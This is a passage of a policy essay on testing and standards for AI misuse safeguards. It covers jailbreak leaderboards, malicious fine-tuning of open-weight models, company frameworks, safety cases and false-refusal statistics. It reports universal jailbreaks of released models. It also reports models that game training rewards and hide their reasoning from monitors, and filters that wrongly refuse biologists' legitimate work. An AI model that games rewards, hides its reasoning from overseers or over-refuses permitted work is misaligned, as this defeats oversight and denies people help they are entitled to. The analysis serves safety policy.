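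FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If its 1,000 random attacks were an even sample of those combinations, then by the 3/n rule, finding no universal jailbreak among them would still be compatible with 0.3% of the combinations being universal jailbreaks, or 300,000 in every 100 million. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. It lists among its exclusions an automated method that the AI Security Institute had announced in February 2026, which produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

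Both models that passed had recently been jailbroken. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also cites one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within days the US government restricted access to it because of a cyber jailbreak. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the problem was addressed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. These cases show how much a pass depends on the date of the test and the choice of attacks. They are consistent with FAR.AI's results, since the developers had repaired the known weaknesses and FAR.AI was looking for different ones.

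FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as companies release new models, but the July results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. This claim is narrower than finding no universal jailbreak, because it depends on what Anthropic counts as critical.

### Retraining tests for open-weight models

None of these tests is enough for an open-weight model, because they measure only how it behaves before anyone retrains it. Testers should assume that the refusals will be removed, and measure what the model can do without them and how much more it can do after training for the harmful task.

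Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it deliberately trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. On tests of dangerous abilities, the retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a large advance over them. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because of these results.

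This was a much harder test than sending prompts. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than nearly any attacker, so an outsider was less likely to have done much better at the time. But the test gives only a lower limit on what people can eventually get from the model, because training methods and tools improve while the released weights stay in circulation. The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if OpenAI was right that o3 was safe enough, and OpenAI made that judgement about a model it could still monitor and withdraw.

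Retraining tests can also expose safeguards that work only at first, which tests of the original model alone would miss. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an assessment of open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Other published results leave this out. For example, Moonshot's hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro is for the model as released, and FAR.AI's July comparison included no open-weight models. Developers' own retraining tests also need outside checks, since other researchers have broken supposedly tamper-resistant protections sooner than their developers reported.

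An image generator needs a similar test, as Kamachee and colleagues recommend. A safeguard against nudification may still reduce abuse if retraining can defeat it but takes considerable skill and gives poor images, at least until someone shares a good retrained version. For a biology model, one capable group that succeeds in retraining it could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to find out what that group would end up with before deciding whether to publish the weights.

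## What a released model's safeguards should have to show

Tests can show how hard a model's safeguards are to break, but someone still has to decide how hard they should be to break. AI companies mostly decide this themselves, under safety frameworks they wrote. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, those frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation in the European Union, California and New York.

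### The standards now in force

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. "Significantly more likely" allows some added risk, but the policy gives no figure for it. If a model could substitute for the few specialists able to develop new weapons, its safeguards should also withstand teams with millions of dollars.

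Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but promises less itself. It has committed to keeping its protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. It expects these to meet the recommendation for known weapons, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. According to GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

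OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company must judge a safety case adequate before making the model generally available.

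The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it must set their own limits on acceptable risk in advance, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model stays within those limits.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, close to the California law.

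So none of these six standards contains a maximum probability of catastrophe. They also leave the first judgment to the developer:

| Standard | Who decides whether a model meets it | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The recommended safeguards include protecting the weights from theft |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Same thresholds; OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test it |
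| Google DeepMind | A governance body inside the company | Treats a release of weights as a way to lose the safeguards |
| EU code | The developer, supervised by the European Commission's AI Office | Safeguards must suit the form of release and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning |
| California | The developer; the attorney general can sue over violations | No separate standard |
| New York | The developer; the attorney general can sue over violations | No separate standard |

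Anthropic's reports on its models' risks, due every three to six months, must also explain whether the benefits justify those risks. The Health and Safety Executive's objection to weighing costs against benefits applies here, because large enough benefits could justify almost any risk.

Outside checks on Anthropic's judgment are limited. The company must get external review of a risk report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report leaves out important information about a model capable of automating AI research. Another outside party checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

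### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

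OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards, although it thought some universal jailbreaks probably existed. In practice, "sufficiently minimized" allows a Critical model to go on sale with safeguards that someone can probably defeat. That may be reasonable if such jailbreaks are hard to find and OpenAI fixes them quickly. But without a figure for what counts as sufficient, an outsider can't tell how narrowly the model passed or what result would have made it fail.

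OpenAI was also changing the standard while applying it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The company had good reason to revise it, since nobody had used the Critical rules on a real model before. Still, a limit does little to restrain a developer that can change it when a model gets close.

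### One harm-reduction standard, or a minimum bar

Some people would judge all misuse safeguards by how much harm they prevent, without trying to set a ceiling on risk. Rescorla's view that developers can't stop sophisticated users supports this approach. Rescorla also argues that because training is imperfect, nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. If that is right, a developer can't prove that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. It would do better to spend its money on whatever reduces harm most, which may be DNA screening rather than another filter.

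Unpredictability is a weaker argument for harm reduction than it seems, because a developer needs the same unknown probability of catastrophe to work out how much expected harm a safeguard prevents. For deepfakes, the developer can count images instead, but there is nothing to count for biological attacks, so the harm-reduction standard would also rest on an estimate, with no limit to compare that estimate with.

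A minimum bar avoids the estimate. FAR.AI's version requires only that a model have the known defences its competitors already use, which a tester can check in a few days. But if every company had weak safeguards, they would all pass. The bar still makes sense as a first requirement for any hosted model, whatever further standard applies.

### A ceiling backed by a safety case

Clymer and colleagues' safety case for a hosted assistant starts from one claim, that releasing the assistant does not add more than a stated amount of risk. Clymer and colleagues support it with three others:

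- The assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one specified route.
- The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep that added risk below the limit.
- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

Each of these rests on narrower claims, such as that the testers are more skilled than real novices and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. This is useful because critics can attack a particular claim. For example, Anthropic has caught trained scientists using its models in ways that could support weapons work, which is evidence against any case that considers only novices. A developer can also strengthen the claim about its testers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as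 hundreds of outside bounty hunters combined.

To set the limit, Clymer and colleagues suggest turning the risk levels a developer has described in words into numbers, then showing that the new model, with its safeguards, is no riskier than an unprotected model of some lower capability. Suppose a company released last year's model without special safeguards because it raised a novice's chance of success by only 0.02 percentage points. This year's model, with its safeguards on, would have to stay within the same figure. This method keeps a company's decisions consistent, but if last year's decision was too lax, this year's will be too.

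A safety case can also fail because its argument is wrong. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if they are all true and 10% if any is false. The overall chance is about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the cases where a claim is false. A reviewer who wants to enforce a ceiling of 1% should therefore spend less time checking the 0.1% estimate and more time checking the weakest claim.

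Developers are some way from this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which is about training models, not releasing them, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the right structure in its section on models that might act harmfully of their own accord, where it numbers its claims and supports each in turn. But its conclusions are words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", rather than probabilities that could be multiplied together.

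Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has endorsed the general idea of a ceiling on risk without giving a figure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small. The essay proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. These measures would at least let someone other than the developer examine the argument.

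### Added risk and a moving baseline

A developer whose model can't meet a ceiling may argue that if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available, withholding the new one protects nobody and gives up its benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave room for this argument. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic allows itself to justify a decision partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose.

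The argument is sound for a single release, but small increases in risk compound if each new model becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose three developers each release four models a year, and each model may raise the risk by up to 10% over the riskiest one already available. If every release adds the full 10%, the risk more than triples in a year (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). Two developers could also take turns citing each other's models as the baseline.

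A fixed baseline prevents this. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapons compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change the threshold. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk from its framework by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

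But a fixed threshold determines only when a model needs strong safeguards. The decision to release can still depend on what rivals have done. When it does, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which must compare the company's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. These rules are useful for honesty and would help a regulator see total risk rising, but they don't stop it from rising.

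### Removing or withholding the capability

The surest way to meet a ceiling is to release a model that lacks the dangerous ability. Developers can try to leave the knowledge out of the training data, but Moonshot's partial success with hacking shows that this is hard when a dangerous skill overlaps with a useful one. Casper and colleagues raise two more practical problems. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Nobody knows whether a model could also work out dangerous abilities from harmless material that passed the filter.

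If a developer can't remove the ability, it can choose not to release the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

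They mainly worried that people could not control the models. Mills describes models that get better at gaming the rewards used in training and that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. This also matters for misuse, because refusal training and safety tests are little help if a model behaves differently in use. The sources were anonymous and the report gives no figure for "many", so it is better evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies than of what most of their staff believe.

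OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills quotes Anthropic as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic has a point about internal models, since withholding a model from the public removes nearly all the potential misusers but leaves thieves and the developer's own staff. For its most advanced threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends controls that would prevent any insider, including the chief executive, from getting significant help in causing a catastrophe.

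Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a training delay alone doesn't keep a finished model off the market. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened, which suggests that investors did not regard the decision as a disaster, though one morning's price proves little.

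### Ten thousand refusals for each malicious request

Strict safeguards also stop honest people, and the rarer the attackers, the worse the ratio. Suppose one request in ten million is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest:

10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one

At 2 billion requests a day, roughly OpenAI's volume in 2025, the filter would face 200 malicious requests and block 2 million legitimate ones, or 0.1%. That rate is realistic. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the first version of its filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, and later that a newer version refused 0.05%. At those rates, the filter would block 38,000 and 5,000 legitimate requests, respectively, for each malicious one it faced.

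The same filter makes far fewer wrong refusals per abusive request when used against nudification, because abuse is more common. If one in 100 requests to an image editor is abusive, then 10,000 requests include 100 abusive ones, and the filter wrongly blocks about ten legitimate ones. The ratio of wrong refusals to abusive requests is therefore highest where developers need the strictest safeguards.

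Whether 10,000 refusals are too many depends on what they prevent. If each takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, they cost $10,000 in total. Blocking one malicious request is worth that much if the request had more than a one-in-500-million chance of leading to an attack that would cost $5 trillion. A serious attacker's request could easily exceed that chance. A vague question from a merely curious person might not, so a filter that treats both as malicious will look better in a test than it is.

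The average also doesn't show how unevenly wrong refusals can fall on users. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the wrong refusals fall on them, biologists have 10% of those requests refused while other users see no wrong refusals. Biologists and security researchers have complained about such refusals. A researcher who can't get help with a vaccine may lose far more than a dollar, and the public may lose something too.

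Developers can wrongly ban fewer users by waiting for several flagged requests. Suppose one user in ten million is an attacker, and the filter flags 90% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary user's. After one flag, the chance that the user is an attacker is about one in 11,000. After two flags it is about one in 13, and after three it is 99%.

That calculation treats the flags as independent, but a specialist's flags are not. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a virologist whose everyday work trips the filter 20% of the time. There are then 1,000 virologists for each attacker, and eight of them will have three flags after three requests. A developer that banned everyone with three flags would ban about 11 virologists for each attacker it banned. Retrying makes this worse. Rescorla observes that AI systems sometimes refuse innocuous requests, which gives honest users a reason to try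 again. A run of refused attempts is therefore not good evidence of bad intent.

### Vetted users and laxer rivals

The developer could identify the virologists and exempt them from its filter. Anthropic grants trusted users exemptions from its filters, and OpenAI has a programme for security researchers called Trusted Access for Cyber. In the example, if every virologist were exempt, almost everyone left with three flags would be an attacker. The developer could then make the filter stricter for everyone else with little harm to science.

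Vetting works best for people at well-known institutions, so students, independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries may still face the stricter filter. Vetting also gives the least protection against the people who could do the most harm with a model's help. A scientist planning an attack may have excellent credentials, and a thief may use a real scientist's account. Exempt users therefore need more monitoring than other users. Exempting them only for the work they have described would also be safer than switching the filter off.

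Strict safeguards may also drive people to laxer models, including open-weight ones. Suppose an attacker would have a 1% chance of success with a strict model's full help and a 0.5% chance with the best lax model. If the strict model refuses and the attacker switches to the lax one, the refusal only halves the risk.

Honest users may leave too, and a researcher who switches to an unmonitored model gives up the protections of the hosted one. Rescorla considers it critical to have both hosted and open-weight models from trusted providers, because a model from an untrusted source may itself be malicious. The risk of losing honest users is a good reason to avoid needless refusals, but a weaker reason to relax the few that protect against mass killing. Relaxing those would certainly give attackers access to a better model, while the customers the developer hoped to keep might have stayed anyway.

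### The same model, hosted and open-weight

A hypothetical model edits photographs and answers scientific questions. Its developer has added refusal training, filters and account monitoring. Without the model, people would use other tools to attempt nudification a million times a year and would succeed 800,000 times. Twenty people a year would also attempt a biological attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success.

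The developer first offers the model as a hosted service, and everyone tries it before anything else. The safeguards let through 5% of the nudification attempts, or 50,000. The other 950,000 move to the older tools, where 80% succeed, for a total of 810,000 fake nudes. The would-be killers are more persistent, so 10% of them get past the safeguards, and the model's full help raises their chance of success to 0.5%.

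The developer then publishes the weights. Someone removes the refusals and shares the modified model. In the worst case, all one million nudification attempts succeed, and all 20 attackers have the model's full help.

| What the release adds in a year | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes, on top of 800,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of at least one biological attack succeeding, on top of 2.0% | 0.8 percentage points | 7.6 percentage points |

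For deepfakes, the hosted version does well under the harm-reduction standard. An unprotected service would have added 200,000 images, and the safeguards prevent 95% of them. The remaining 10,000 still matter, and the developer has to keep closing gaps in the safeguards as they appear.

The open-weight version increases abuse by a quarter. Whether that is acceptable depends on the model's benefits and on what else the developer could have done. If it could have halved the increase by leaving nudity out of the training data, it should have, because that has few drawbacks and remains partly effective after release. A reasonable person could then defend publishing the image editor, since most of the abuse would have happened anyway, but others would still object to 100,000 more victims.

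If the ceiling for biological misuse is one added percentage point a year, the hosted version barely passes. It would fail if leakage rose from 10% to 13%, so the developer needs to keep testing and have a plan to restrict the model quickly. The developer also needs good security against theft of the weights.

The open-weight version exceeds the ceiling more than sevenfold, although it is the same model, released with the same safeguards. Nobody can withdraw the weights, so the excess risk continues. If nothing else changed, the chance of at least one successful attack over five years would be about 39%, compared with 10% without the model. To pass, the model would have to raise each attacker's chance of success by no more than about 0.05 percentage points, even after a capable group had retrained it. Filtering the training data might achieve that, but the developer would have to show it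 with retraining tests before publication. A developer that couldn't show this could offer biology help only through the hosted service and publish a less capable model.

The result changes if someone else has already published an equally capable model. Each of the 20 attackers then has a 0.5% chance of success whatever the developer does, so releasing its model adds almost no risk and passes a test of added risk. The total risk is still far above what anyone would have accepted at the start. A limit on added risk therefore has to apply to the first developer that would publish a model with a dangerous ability, because the limit can do little once such a model's weights are public.
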